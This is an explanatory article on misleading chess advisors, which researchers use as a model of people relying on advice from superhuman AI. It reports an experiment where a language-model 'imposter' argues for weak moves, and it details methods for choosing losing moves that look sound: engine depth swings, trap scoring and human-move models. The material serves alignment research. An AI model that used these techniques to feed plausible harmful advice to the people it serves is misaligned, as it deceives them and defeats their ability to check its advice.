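# Misleading superhuman advisors built from game-engine analysis

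## What is a misleading chess advisor, and why build one from an engine?

A misleading chess advisor is a person or program that recommends moves to a weaker player to make that player lose without noticing the intent. One way to build one is to start from a chess engine, a program such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero that searches future moves and scores positions far better than any human. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, have proposed these advisors as a small model of a larger problem. People may soon depend on advice from systems that know much more than they do, with no direct way to tell whether the advice serves them.

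An advisee plays chess against an opponent while an advisor much stronger than either player recommends moves. The advisee always makes the final choice. An honest advisor tries to help the advisee win, a misleading advisor of similar strength tries to make the advisee lose, and the advisee doesn't know which one is giving the advice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version in which one advisor is randomly assigned for the whole game, and the advisee knows the odds of getting each type but not which was assigned. In other versions, several advisors argue in the same conversation. The advice can be a move alone, a list of moves, or a move with a justification.

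An advisor can be tested on single positions instead of a whole game. In *AI debate*, Richard Willis (2023) gave readers single positions, one with a written debate between two imaginary AIs, and asked them to choose as if they were playing a serious game without a computer. Single positions are quick, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. Full games take hours, but they give an advisor time to earn the player's trust before misleading them.

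Miller and colleagues add a condition on the odds: misleading advisors must be common enough that always ignoring the advice beats always following it. Some arithmetic shows what this requires. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Let *b* be the advisee's average result without help, *h* the result of always obeying an honest advisor, and *m* the result of always obeying a misleading one. If the advisor is honest with probability *p*, blind obedience pays when

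p > (b − m) / (h − m).

Between equal players, *b* is 0.5, and if honest advice nearly always wins and misleading advice nearly always loses, the threshold is near one half. In an almost hopeless position, with *b* at 0.05, the threshold falls to about one in twenty. The advisee should then follow even an advisor who is probably hostile, because they have so little left to lose. Miller and colleagues wanted to keep such positions out of the experiment, since it can't measure how well people judge advice when they should follow it blindly. The interesting positions are those where a person gains only by telling good recommendations from bad ones.

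### The gap and the answer key

Suppose people ask a very capable AI system for a drug design, or for a method of making its own successors safe, and can't check the answer by working it out themselves. An experiment on this situation needs an advisor more capable than the people it advises, and an answer key so that the experimenter can tell afterwards which advice was bad. It is hard to get both, because when a system is better than every expert, there is usually nobody who can write the key.

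Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, which are computed from past results. Only the difference between two players' ratings matters. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, which is 0.76 for a lead of 200 points and 0.91 for 400. According to *Playing Chess With the Devil*, a blog post from around 2015, engines on ordinary laptops were already rated well above 3100, while the best humans struggled to reach 2900. An amateur rated 1500 is 1600 points below a 3100-rated engine and, by the formula, should score about one ten-thousandth of a point per game against it. That figure is rough because ratings from different pools of players aren't directly comparable. Willis, for instance, gave the upper limit for his puzzles as 1900 on the website Lichess, 1700 on Chess.com and 1500 in the ratings of FIDE, the international federation,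 and meant about the same strength by all three.

Even an advisee who can read the engine's calculations may not understand why the moves work. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) reports that engines frequently recommend move sequences that most players, especially non-experts, can't follow.

### How to read a move and an engine's score

Chess players write moves in a short code. In Qd5, Q is the queen and d5 is the square it moves to. K, R, B and N stand for king, rook, bishop and knight, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. The letters a to h name the columns from White's left to right, and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, counted from White's side. An x marks a capture, + marks a check and # marks checkmate. The number in front counts turns, so "21. Qd5" is White's twenty-first move, and "21… Ra7", with dots, is Black's answer.

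Every chess position has a true value: win, draw or loss with perfect play from both sides. People have computed this value for endings with a handful of pieces by reasoning backwards from positions where the game is over. The full game is far too large for this, so engines estimate the value instead. An engine lists the legal moves, then the replies to each, and so on. At some point it stops, scores the positions it has reached, and works back from those scores to the current position, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself.

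The resulting score is called the evaluation, and it is usually measured in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* gives the example of +1.50, which means that the player to move is, figuratively, a pawn and a half ahead. The same slides give an alternative scale, the expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. A player with a 50 percent chance of winning and a 30 percent chance of drawing has an expected score of 0.65.

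Search depth is how many single moves ahead the engine has searched when it reports an evaluation. The main line is the sequence of best replies by both sides, as calculated by the engine. A refutation is the reply, or sequence of replies, that shows a move to be bad.

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which White was choosing between 21. Qd3 and 21. Qd5. Qd5 looks excellent because the queen attacks both black rooks and protects a white pawn that is one step from promotion. But Black can answer 21… Be3+, which drives the king to h1, and then play the bishop to d4, where it blocks the column by which the queen would retreat. The queen is then in danger of being trapped. A player who looks only one move ahead sees the attack on the rooks but misses this danger, which lies several moves further on. The evaluation of Qd5 falls once the search gets that far.

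The same episode is a good argument for using an engine. All the advisors in that game were human. Zane, the honest one, recommended Qd5. The player known as aphyer, whose job was to mislead, also thought Qd5 was the best move, and so steered the advisee away from it by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. Engine analysis afterwards showed that the worry was correct, so the deception had saved the advisee from what aphyer later called a potentially game-losing blunder. Human deceivers of moderate strength can't be relied on to mislead because they don't reliably know which moves lose. The ability gap was also too narrow for Zane to find an opponent that would always beat the advisee and always lose to the advisors.

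An engine largely removes both problems and is easy to get. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) describes a nonprofit chess site, with more than 90 million games a month, where any player can replay a finished game and get Stockfish's assessment of every move for free. (Because of this easy access, an experimenter has to keep the advisees from using an engine.) But an engine doesn't measure how a move looks to a person. It gives a losing move the same evaluation whether a beginner would reject it at once or a master would fall for it. The deception also has to come from the designer, who writes the rule that picks which losing move to recommend.

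### Three kinds of bad advice

The most familiar kind of misleading advice is an honest mistake. Zane wanted the advisee to win, but backed Qd5 because Zane had misjudged the position. Chris Land, a FIDE Master who commented on the plans for these games, observed that weak players' remarks tend to be true but not the most relevant. In his example, the game begins 1. e4 Nf6 2. e5, and White's pawn attacks the black knight on f6. A weak player might suggest 2… Nc6 because it brings out a second knight and attacks the pawn. Both reasons are correct, but White then takes the first knight. Land also thought that almost any human advice will look deceptive if the opponent is reasonably strong. If he is right, we can infer very little about an advisor's intent from one bad recommendation.

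A program can pick bad moves at random from the list of legal moves without an engine, because in most positions most legal moves are poor. But most of them are poor in ways that people notice. The weakened engines that websites offer to beginners used to have a related fault. Land calls the handicaps of earlier decades artificial and dates the first competent imitations of human mistakes by these engines to 2023. Miller and colleagues point out that an obvious blunder gives a misleading advisor away, so the advisee not only rejects that move but stops listening.

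A misleading advisor recommends plausible losing moves, chosen because a player of a given strength would judge them sound even though deep analysis shows that they lose. Miller and colleagues describe them as moves that "superficially look good" but turn out badly a few moves later, and they insist that whether a move looks good depends on human perception, not on chess itself. The same move can seem plausible to a player rated 1200 and absurd to one rated 2000.

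An advisor can also mislead by leaving out a strong move, even if everything it says about the other moves is true. When Land goes over games with students, he sometimes stops at a position and offers three moves. The students compare them and explain their choice, but overlook a fourth move that gives immediate checkmate. He concludes that a deceiver can recommend a weak move over even weaker ones and never mention the strong one.

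Sound moves can also look bad, which makes the honest advisor's job harder. Later in the same game, Zane proposed 30. f7, a sacrifice leading to a simplified ending that Zane judged winning, but the others were too suspicious to accept it. Miller and colleagues note that perfect play in endings can look weird to humans. An honest advisor may therefore have to pass over the best move for one the advisee will trust.

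*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found that a deceptive member hurt a group's chess results more than a weak but honest one, though the members were language models and not people. Four copies of the model Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed each move and voted on it, playing against Stockfish set to a rating of 2200. With four honest members, the group finished a typical game 198 centipawns ahead. Replacing one member with a weak but honest player lowered that result by 107 centipawns. Replacing one with an "imposter", instructed to argue for a weak move, lowered it by 314, and an imposter with more refined strategies lowered it by about 480.

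The group coped much better with a weak honest player than with an imposter. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from persuasion. An imposter argues for a weak move every turn, while a weak honest player presumably suggests good moves some of the time, so part of the extra damage may reflect how often the advice was bad. The sample is also small, at twenty games per condition.

### Where the idea came from, and what exists now

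James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy, Olle Häggström and Stuart Armstrong made the proposal in a paper circulated in September 2020 and later published in the proceedings of a 2021 workshop on AI safety. They imagined training both kinds of advisor by machine learning, and hoped that somebody else would do it. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, suggested on Facebook a version that needed no training, in which chess players would get advice from three experts, two of them lying, to see whether they played better. He wanted to know whether people could hand the work of making AI safe to AI systems they can't trust. Zane took this up on the forum LessWrong and organised two games. The forum's index of posts, *Chess*, dates the call for volunteers to 25 October 2023. The advisors were supposed to work without engines and explain their own reasoning or lie about it, so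 a program served only as the opponent.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an engine-based misleading advisor on human advisees, though a student project or an obscure forum post could easily exist. The closest published work is the study by Le Mercier and colleagues, which differs in two important ways. Stockfish picks four candidate moves of graded quality and scores them, but the imposter never receives the scores, so it has to work out for itself which moves are harmful. The imposter is also the same model as the agents it tries to fool, so there is no gap in ability between them.

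In their experiments, warning the agents that an imposter might be present, when there was none, cut the group's typical lead from 198 centipawns to 46.5, a larger drop than the weak honest member caused. The same warning helped when there was a real imposter. Suspicion alone can therefore hurt play, at least among these models. In the human version, a comparison between advised and unadvised players would not separate this harm from the damage done by bad advice.

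Other recent work uses honest advice. In the simulations of *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a strong engine helps a weaker one, and a single well-timed move raises the weaker side's average score from 0.51 to between 0.66 and 0.71, depending on how the moment is chosen. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) gave learners the best moves in simple puzzles, with no explanation, an empty one or a useful one, and then tested what they had understood. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes the largest study with people. About 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games in which a program sometimes revealed the best move at a critical moment, sometimes only flagged the moment as important, and sometimes stayed silent. Researchers can evidently recruit people to receive engine advice on that scale,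 but these players had no reason to suspect that the advice was meant to make them lose.

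## How can an engine find losing moves that look sound?

An unmodified engine helps an honest advisor more than a misleading one, as a reader argued in the comments on Zane's first Deception Chess game, where people were discussing whether advisors should have engines. The honest advisor only has to repeat the engine's top move. The misleading advisor learns from the engine which move to steer the advisee away from, but still has to find a bad move that looks sound. The reader thought somebody might modify an engine for the dishonest side or give it a custom interface, but added that this "sounds nontrivial".

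Most of the information needed to find losing moves that look sound is in the scores of the moves that the engine examines and discards. A designer who records those scores can see which moves lose, how deep the engine had to search before the loss showed, and what the opponent must play to prove it. A human move model, which predicts the choices of players of a given rating, is a better guide to how a move looks to a person, but it needs a list of losing moves, which the engine can supply.

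### From all the legal moves to a few candidates

An engine usually reports one move and its main line. A setting called MultiPV (for "multiple principal variations", another name for main lines) makes it report several moves, each with its own evaluation. To save time, an ordinary search drops a move once it proves worse than the best one found so far, so inferior moves don't get exact scores. With MultiPV set to five, the engine calculates exact scores for the five best moves.

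Losing moves often rank below fifth. The designer can increase the number of moves the engine lists until it includes every legal move, typically thirty or forty in the middle of a game, or play each move and have the engine analyse the resulting position. Both methods are slow, but this matters little if the designer prepares the positions in advance. Engines search to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on, so one long run gives each move's score at every depth.

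The next step is to turn evaluations into expected scores, because centipawns are a poor measure of harm. As Lichess explains, losing 300 centipawns from an equal position is a major blunder, while losing them in a game already won or lost makes almost no difference. The site uses this formula:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

The constants cancel, and dividing by 100 leaves

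expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

The result makes more sense as an expected score, though Lichess calls it a chance of winning. The formula gives 50 percent for an equal position, and many equal games end in draws. Dropping 300 centipawns from equality lowers a player's expected score from 0.50 to 0.25, while dropping 300 from a lead of 1000 lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.93.

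Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shallow search scores a move at +0.8 and a deep search scores it at −2.4. The expected score falls from about 0.57 to about 0.29. The difference, 0.28, is the move's depth swing, which measures how much better the move looks in the shallow search than in the deep one. The damage is the best move's expected score minus this move's, both taken from the deep search. If the deep search scores the best move at +0.3, an expected score of 0.53, the advisee loses 0.24 of a point by following the bad advice.

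Here are five invented moves from one position, with the evaluations in pawns and everything else in expected score:

| Move | Shallow evaluation | Deep evaluation | Shallow score | Deep score | Swing | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.52 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Tempting attack | +0.8 | −2.4 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Piece left undefended | −3.0 | −3.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
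| Small inaccuracy | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Slow concession | −0.9 | −2.1 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

A simple filter keeps only moves that do at least 0.20 of damage, which removes the small inaccuracy. It then discards moves that the opponent can refute at once. A search three or four single moves deep finds most of these, so the filter could drop any move with a shallow score below 0.35. This removes the undefended piece, which does the most damage but which the advisee would notice. The tempting attack and the slow concession remain. Both thresholds are arbitrary, and a designer would have to tune them on real players.

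The right conversion from centipawns to expected score depends on who is playing. Lichess uses games among players rated 2300 as its benchmark. The forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* contrasts its curve with a much steeper one in Stockfish's documentation, where a one-pawn lead means about a 50 percent chance of winning and almost no chance of losing. That is an expected score of nearly 0.75, compared with 0.59 from the Lichess formula. Stockfish's figure describes games between engines, which rarely lose an advantage, so the Lichess curve suits human players better.

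For an advisee rated 1500, even that curve is probably too steep, since a weak opponent often fails to punish a mistake. A designer could fit a new curve to games at the right level. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* does this for grandmasters. It uses Stockfish to analyse about 4,500 recent games, considers only those with a player rated over 2500 and a rating difference under 50 points, and calculates how well players scored from a given advantage.

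### What keeps a refutation out of sight

Two moves with the same deep score can differ greatly in how easy they are to recognize as bad, depending on how the opponent can refute them. The designer plays the candidate move on the board and runs MultiPV again, this time for the opponent. The output shows whether one reply refutes the move or several do, whether the refutation starts with a capture, a check or a quiet move, and how many moves pass before the opponent's advantage becomes obvious.

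A losing move is harder to spot when fewer replies refute it, because people check a move by trying a few answers for the other side and stop if the move holds up. An advisee who tries three replies is likely to find a refutation if there are four, but if there is only one, they will usually miss it and feel reassured that the move is sound.

An earlier move in the game where White had to choose between Qd3 and Qd5 also shows this. One of the dishonest advisors suggested 17. d6, advancing a pawn, and the suggestion met little resistance. Zane considered 17… cxd6 and 17… c6, saw that White would do well after either, and missed 17… b6. That reply attacks the bishop protecting the advanced pawn, without capturing anything or giving check. Zane later called 17. d6 White's first big mistake of the game.

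There is some evidence that people overlook quiet moves more than forcing ones. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, studied how people play the ending of king and queen against king and rook, using an informal study of master games and his own experiments. He found that players with the queen often give check and set up short threats, but rarely play a waiting move that leaves the opponent with only harmful moves. A losing move is therefore less likely to look sound if its refutation begins with a capture, unless the capture itself looks absurd, as when the opponent gives up a queen for a pawn.

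**Second-best moves** are the easiest candidates to collect. The designer looks for positions where the first move on the MultiPV list avoids losing and the second loses. Often the two moves have the same purpose but put the same piece on neighbouring squares or make the same capture with different pieces. The refutation exploits that small difference. It is hard to spot because it may run for many ordinary moves without a capture, and several replies may work, so no single moment stands out. The slow concession in the table is one example.

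A big gap between the best and second-best moves doesn't guarantee that the second-best move looks sound. If the opponent has just taken a queen, recapturing is by far the best move and every alternative is obviously bad. The check for immediate refutations has to remove those cases.

**Moves with a large depth swing** look good at low search depth and much worse at high depth, probably because the opponent has a refutation that the shallow search doesn't reach. *Finding Traps with Stockfish*, a Lichess blog post, uses this signal. The refutation is at least as long as the shallow search. Often only one reply starts it, because the engine would tend to find a refutation sooner if several replies worked. That reply can be a quiet move whose point comes later, or a sacrifice that a shallow search scores as lost material.

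Jansen gives an example from the tenth game of a 1991 world championship qualifying match. Ivanchuk, one of the best players in the world, played 28. Qb7 as White against Yusupov. The chess program Deep Thought also ranked that move first when it searched 6 and 7 single moves deep, with White ahead by about the value of a queen. At greater depths, its evaluation of the move dropped to a draw. The move that would probably have won, 28. Nce7, ranked fifth at depth 5 and first only from depth 8. This is only one position, chosen to illustrate the point, although Jansen says he had many similar ones.

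Larger collections of games support the same connection. *Measuring Level-K Reasoning, Satisficing, and Human Error in Game-Play Data* (Biswas and Regan, 2015) relates human error to how evaluations change as the engine searches deeper. "Level-k" reasoning refers to how many steps ahead people think about each other's choices, so search depth is a natural counterpart in chess. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* describes Regan's statistical model of human play, which takes no chess information except the values of the moves at various depths. One of its terms lets the values at lower depths change how bad a move appears. The model wouldn't need that term if people judged moves only by their final evaluation.

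Depth swing still misses many losing moves that look sound. Modern engines skip most branches and extend others, so depth 8 in Stockfish isn't equivalent to depth 8 in Deep Thought, and neither is equivalent to a person looking eight moves ahead. Stockfish also scores positions with a neural network that can detect a long-term advantage with hardly any search. A move that wrecks White's pawn structure may therefore score badly from depth 1 onward and show no swing, even though an amateur sees nothing wrong with it. A designer who selects moves by swing alone gets mostly tactical deceptions.

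**Moves that walk into a trap** offer the advisee some bait, such as winning a pawn or attacking two rooks, but give the opponent a forced win, a sequence that works whatever the advisee replies. They differ from the previous group in structure, though many moves belong to both. A designer can look for traps directly by searching for forced wins after every capture or threat.

The refutation of a trap is usually short and forcing after its first move, and often only one first move works. The refutation is hardest to see when that move is quiet, because the advisee sees a concrete gain and no apparent threat to it. Chess puzzles are a good source of traps, since a tactical puzzle often starts just after a player has fallen into one. Lichess's puzzle generator uses expected scores, partly to check that a puzzle has only one winning solution. A misleading advisor needs the same test to check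 that a trap has only one refutation.

A player who knows that the advisor may be hostile is likely to distrust bait, such as a free pawn. I expect such a player to accept slow second-best moves more often than baited ones, but no experiment with people has compared the two.

### Programs that set traps for an opponent

Programmers wanted to exploit the gap between shallow and deep search to win games before anyone planned to use it to mislead an advisee. A program that assumes perfect replies rates all losing moves equally, but against a person the choice among them matters a great deal. Jansen (1990), in *Problematic Positions and Speculative Play*, noticed that the exclamation marks chess writers award to brilliant moves must refer to something psychological, because no move can improve the true value of a position.

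His thesis tested whether a program could use this. He chose the ending of queen against rook because a complete database gives the number of moves to a forced win from every position. People played the queen's side and tried to win. Two reference programs defended perfectly, always choosing a move that delayed the loss as long as possible. The "speculative" programs could choose a slightly worse defence if they predicted that a person would respond with a mistake. They looked four single moves ahead and gave each human reply a probability, which they raised for checks and attacks and lowered for waiting moves.

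In the first series, four people and one chess program lost an average of 0.99 moves per turn against a perfect defender and 1.36 against a speculative one. However, the speculative program's own concessions roughly offset this increase, leaving a net result of 0.94, no better than perfect defence. A revised version raised the average error from 0.95 to 1.28 in a second series, again with no net gain. The samples were small, and Jansen thought part of the increase might come from positions in which people make larger errors anyway. Still, the program could use a crude list of habits to find positions that even masters handled worse.

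In one position from these games, the program had two reasonable king moves. The better one left the human player, an International Master, with five best replies, all of which made short threats. The other shortened the program's resistance by one move but left only one best reply, a king move that gave no check and threatened nothing. The program chose the second, and the master replied with a threatening queen move that put the win four moves further away.

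Later programs relied on differences in search depth instead of the list of human habits. *Strategies Anticipating a Difference in Search Depth using Opponent-Model Search* (2001) describes how a program that searches deeper than its opponent can plan around what the opponent will miss. Simulations and experiments in the board game Othello supported the method. Gordon and Reda's "Trappy Minimax" (2006) added a score for each trap.

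*A Trappy Alpha-Beta Search Algorithm in Chinese Chess Computer Game*, by Fang, Chi and Jian, describes a program that considers each move it might play and compares the scores of every reply at successive search depths. In their example, one move guarantees the program a score of 6 against the best reply. Another reply looks very appealing to the opponent at depths 3 to 9 but is considerably worse for them at depth 10. The program multiplies that reply's "trappiness", an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the opponent is to miss the danger, by the program's gain if the opponent falls for it. It adds a scaled version of the largest product to the move's ordinary score and plays the move with the highest total.

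Fang and colleagues calculate trappiness from two scores, both from the opponent's point of view. Let *u* be the score one level before the deepest search and *m* the score at the deepest level. Trappiness is 0 if *u* is no higher than *m*. Otherwise it rises with the gap between them, reaching 0.75 when the gap equals the absolute value of *m* and 1 when the gap is four times that. With *u* at +0.8 and *m* at −2.4, the gap is 3.2 and trappiness is about 0.78.

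The formula exaggerates small changes near equality. A reply that drifts from +0.15 to −0.05 gets the maximum value of 1, although its expected score changes by only 0.02. Multiplying by profit reduces the problem, but it would be better to measure the gap in expected score from the start. The formula also compares only the last two depths, so it can miss moves that would mislead an amateur. A move whose refutation appears at depth 6 may fool an amateur completely, yet its evaluation may not change between depths 19 and 20.

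Tests of these programs give modest support. Gordon and Reda's Othello program earned a higher rating against people on Yahoo! Games with trap-setting than without it, according to *TrappyBeowulf*, a forum thread about adding the method to a chess engine. The result is relevant because the opponents were human, but ratings on an open website are not a controlled comparison.

Fang and colleagues had their program play thousands of games of Chinese chess against other programs. According to the totals in their table, it won about 84 percent against plain minimax search and 66 percent against alpha-beta search at the same depth. Alpha-beta is minimax with the irrelevant branches left out, so at equal depth the two should choose equally good moves. The difference suggests that something besides traps affected the results, and the percentages in the paper's text don't match the table. More usefully,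 Fang and colleagues observe that an opponent who examines every branch to a greater depth than the program won't fall for its traps, though people never search that way.

### Turning the method on an advisee

A trap-setting program plays a move that could lead the opponent into a mistake, whereas a misleading advisor recommends the mistake itself. In the example from Fang and colleagues, the advisor would suggest to the opponent the reply that looks appealing until depth 10. Much of the algorithm is then unnecessary, because the designer can apply the inner calculation, trappiness times profit, to the advisee's legal moves and leave out the step that balances it against the program's position.

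That balance limited Jansen's programs. In his analysis, speculative play is worthwhile when the opponent errs about half the time, the errors are much larger than the program's concessions, and the program can predict them fairly well. A misleading advisor makes no concessions on the board, because its aim is to worsen the advisee's position, so nothing there would offset the increase in human error that Jansen found. The advisor does risk its credibility, which engine evaluations don't measure.

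An advisee also has more reason to suspect a losing move than an opponent, who finds it without help and may never consider that it is a trap. The advisee gets the move from a source with a known chance of being hostile and can spend all their thinking time on it, so they may see a refutation that a hurried opponent would miss. However, the advisor can recommend moves that players would never have thought of, so it isn't limited to mistakes they make unprompted.

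A trap-setting program plays the refutation itself, but in a full game a misleading advisor depends on the advisee's opponent to find it. If that opponent is a person of the advisee's strength, both players will probably miss a refutation that requires a quiet reply followed by ten accurate moves, and the losing move does no harm. The designer can use a strong engine as the opponent, but then the advisee may lose even with sound advice. Otherwise, the filter needs an upper limit on difficulty as well as a lower one, so that it selects refutations the opponent usually finds and the advisee usually misses. That range may be narrow when the two players have similar ability. It exists mainly because the opponent sees the position one move later, with the bad move already on the board. Single-position tests avoid the problem because the engine's deep evaluation determines whether the choice was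 wrong.

An advisor can also use the older form of the method and recommend a nearly sound move that leads to a position where the advisee's next choice is hard, because one quiet move holds and several natural ones lose. Jansen's program did this to the International Master by giving up one move. An engine check of the recommendation would find little wrong with it. To find such moves, the designer runs the candidate filter one turn later, on the positions that follow the opponent's likely replies, and looks for those in which most of the plausible moves fail. Leela's odds-playing bots, which start with less material than their human opponents, also need positions in which people go wrong, but they rely on training instead of a hand-written filter.

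## How can a designer predict which losing moves people will accept?

Whether a losing move looks good depends on human judgment, so the designer needs records of what people do to predict it. Most of those records are ordinary games, which show how often players of a given strength choose a move on their own. A misleading advisor's success depends on how often players choose a move after the advisor recommends it, and there is much less evidence about that.

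### Models of the moves people choose

A shallow engine search is a poor stand-in for a weak player because it plays worse chess without making the mistakes that weak players make. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) limited Stockfish to depths from 1 to 15 and counted how often it chose the move a person had played on Lichess. It matched between 33 and 41 percent of the time. Depth 15 did best for players of almost every level, and all the versions predicted strong players better than weak ones.

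Their alternative is Maia, a model of human moves with the same kind of neural network as Leela. Leela learns from games against itself to find the best move, whereas Maia learns from human games to estimate how likely a person is to play each move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. They gave the network the last six moves by each side, which raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. They left out search because even a small one lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

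Each version predicted moves most accurately for players near the rating it was trained on, with peak accuracy between about 51 and 53 percent. A designer whose advisee is rated 1500 can therefore use the 1500 version to estimate how often such players would play a given losing move without advice.

Later models take ratings as an input. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the original Maia's nine networks with one that adapts to both players' ratings. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, which uses the full history of the game and models how long people think and when they resign. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) calls the most accurate current predictor of human moves. On a shared test of 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, Maia-3 matched the human move 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent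 for Allie with search, 52.0 percent for Maia-2 and 51.6 percent for the original Maia.

The gain over six years is modest. Part of the reason must be that two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and a model given only the position and the rating cannot predict both moves correctly.

Maia-3 represents a rating as a blend of two learned descriptions, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000. A rating of 1500 is 70 percent the weak description and 30 percent the strong one. The designer can set any rating for the advisee and a different one for the opponent. Monroe and colleagues also balanced the training games so that every skill level counted equally, which matters if the advisees are beginners or masters.

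A model can also be fitted to one person. According to *Matilda*, retraining the original Maia on a single player's games adds 4 to 5 points of accuracy but takes at least 5,000 games, while a newer method, Maia4All, needs about 20. An advisor could therefore have a rough model of its advisee before making its first recommendation.

These accuracy figures count how often the model's top choice was the move played. A plausible losing move is often the model's second or third choice, so the designer needs its probability. *UniMaia* (2026) therefore reports both how often the top choice is right and how much probability the model gave to the move the person played. Neither measure directly shows whether moves given a 20 percent probability are played 20 percent of the time. A designer can check that on recorded games, and should check it separately for losing moves, because McIlroy-Young and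 Kleinberg found that accuracy falls as the human's move gets worse. Maia still predicted large blunders better than Leela did, and Maia-2 improved on Maia across most of the range of move quality.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built another network to predict whether a player's next move will be a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained it on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and it clearly beat the simpler methods they compared it with. It predicts how likely a blunder is in a given position, but not which blunder the player will make. Blunders made up half of each training batch, far more than in real games, so the network's raw output is better for ranking positions by risk than for estimating how often people blunder.

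A bigger worry is that Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. An advisee who spends five minutes on a single recommendation will avoid some of the mistakes the model predicts. Maia-2 has a separate version for rapid games, which may suit a slower experiment better, though it is less accurate overall.

Regan's statistical model, described in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, comes from slow games played in person between 2010 and 2019. Its formula shows how a shallow attraction turns into a human mistake:

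p = p₁^E, where E = exp(((δ − hρ) / s)^c)

Here *p₁* is the probability that the player finds the engine's best move, and *δ* is how much worse the given move is. The term *ρ*, calculated from the move's values at lower search depths, shrinks that gap for a move that looks good early in the search. The player's rating determines *h*, *s* and *c*.

Suppose a player finds the best move 40 percent of the time, a bad move has a *δ/s* of 1, and *c* is 1 for simplicity. With no shallow attraction, E is 2.72 and the player chooses the bad move about 8 percent of the time. If shallow attraction halves the apparent gap while the deep evaluation and the best move's probability stay the same, E falls to 1.65 and the probability of choosing the bad move rises to 22 percent.

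### What makes a position hard

A study of human error that relies on engine evaluations inherits the engine's mistakes. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) avoids this by studying endings with few pieces, whose true values are known. A blunder in these endings is a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so the definition needs no threshold. The positions look simple, but amateurs often blunder in them, and even the best players do so often enough to measure. The designer of a misleading advisor would have the correct value of every move in these endings, but an experiment confined to them couldn't use most of the deceptions that a full board allows.

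Guid and Bratko (2013), in *Search-Based Estimation of Problem Difficulty for Humans*, tried to estimate difficulty from search. The number of positions that an engine examines is a poor guide, because people ignore most of them. *Predicting Problem Difficulty in Chess* therefore describes a program that learns to estimate difficulty from the properties of a "meaningful search tree", a reduced tree meant to approximate how a human expert works through the problem. Its data come from players who solved tactical problems and judged how hard they were. In experiments of this kind, a program separated easy problems from difficult ones with high accuracy. In 2025, an adapted version of Maia-2, a model of human moves, won a competition to predict the difficulty of chess puzzles.

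These methods apply quite directly to a misleading advisor. The designer can treat the position after a losing move as a puzzle whose solution is the opponent's refutation. The puzzle's estimated difficulty then indicates how likely the opponent is to find that refutation.

### Choosing a move and accepting one

A human move model can give a losing move a low probability because players see it and reject it, as when it leaves a queen undefended, or because they never think of it, as with a quiet retreat on the far side of the board. A recommendation changes little in the first case, but in the second it may be enough to get the move played. Ranking losing moves by how likely players are to choose them without advice would therefore discard moves they might accept if advised.

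The closest measurement of acceptance in chess concerns judgments of positions rather than moves. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to choose among four answers about who stood better and by how much. The players then saw an adviser's answers and could revise their own. One adviser was an International Master who was right 75 percent of the time, and the other was a casual player who was right 15 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Some players knew which adviser they had, while others knew only that the two were equally likely.

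When players disagreed with the adviser, they switched to the adviser's answer at these rates:

| Adviser | Lower-rated half | Higher-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be strong | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| Not identified | 27.3% | 15.3% |
| Known to be weak | 14.0% | 9.5% |

The middle row best matches an advisee who doesn't know what kind of advisor they have. Players mostly ignored the advice in this row, and Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. The difficulty of the position made no significant difference. If the same held for moves, an advisor would gain little by choosing its errors carefully. That seems unlikely for moves that lose a queen at once, an obvious kind of error that has no equivalent among wrong verdicts on a position.

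People outside chess accept wrong advice much more often. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 people answered questions and could consult ChatGPT. They followed it 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI system's wrong advice in 35 to 44 percent of cases, depending on how it was presented. Richer presentations made people follow the advice more often but did not help them tell when it was wrong.

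*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people adopted AI answers that were usually wrong, and felt more confident as a result. When they were paid for accuracy, they consulted the AI less and overrode it more often, but still relied on it heavily.

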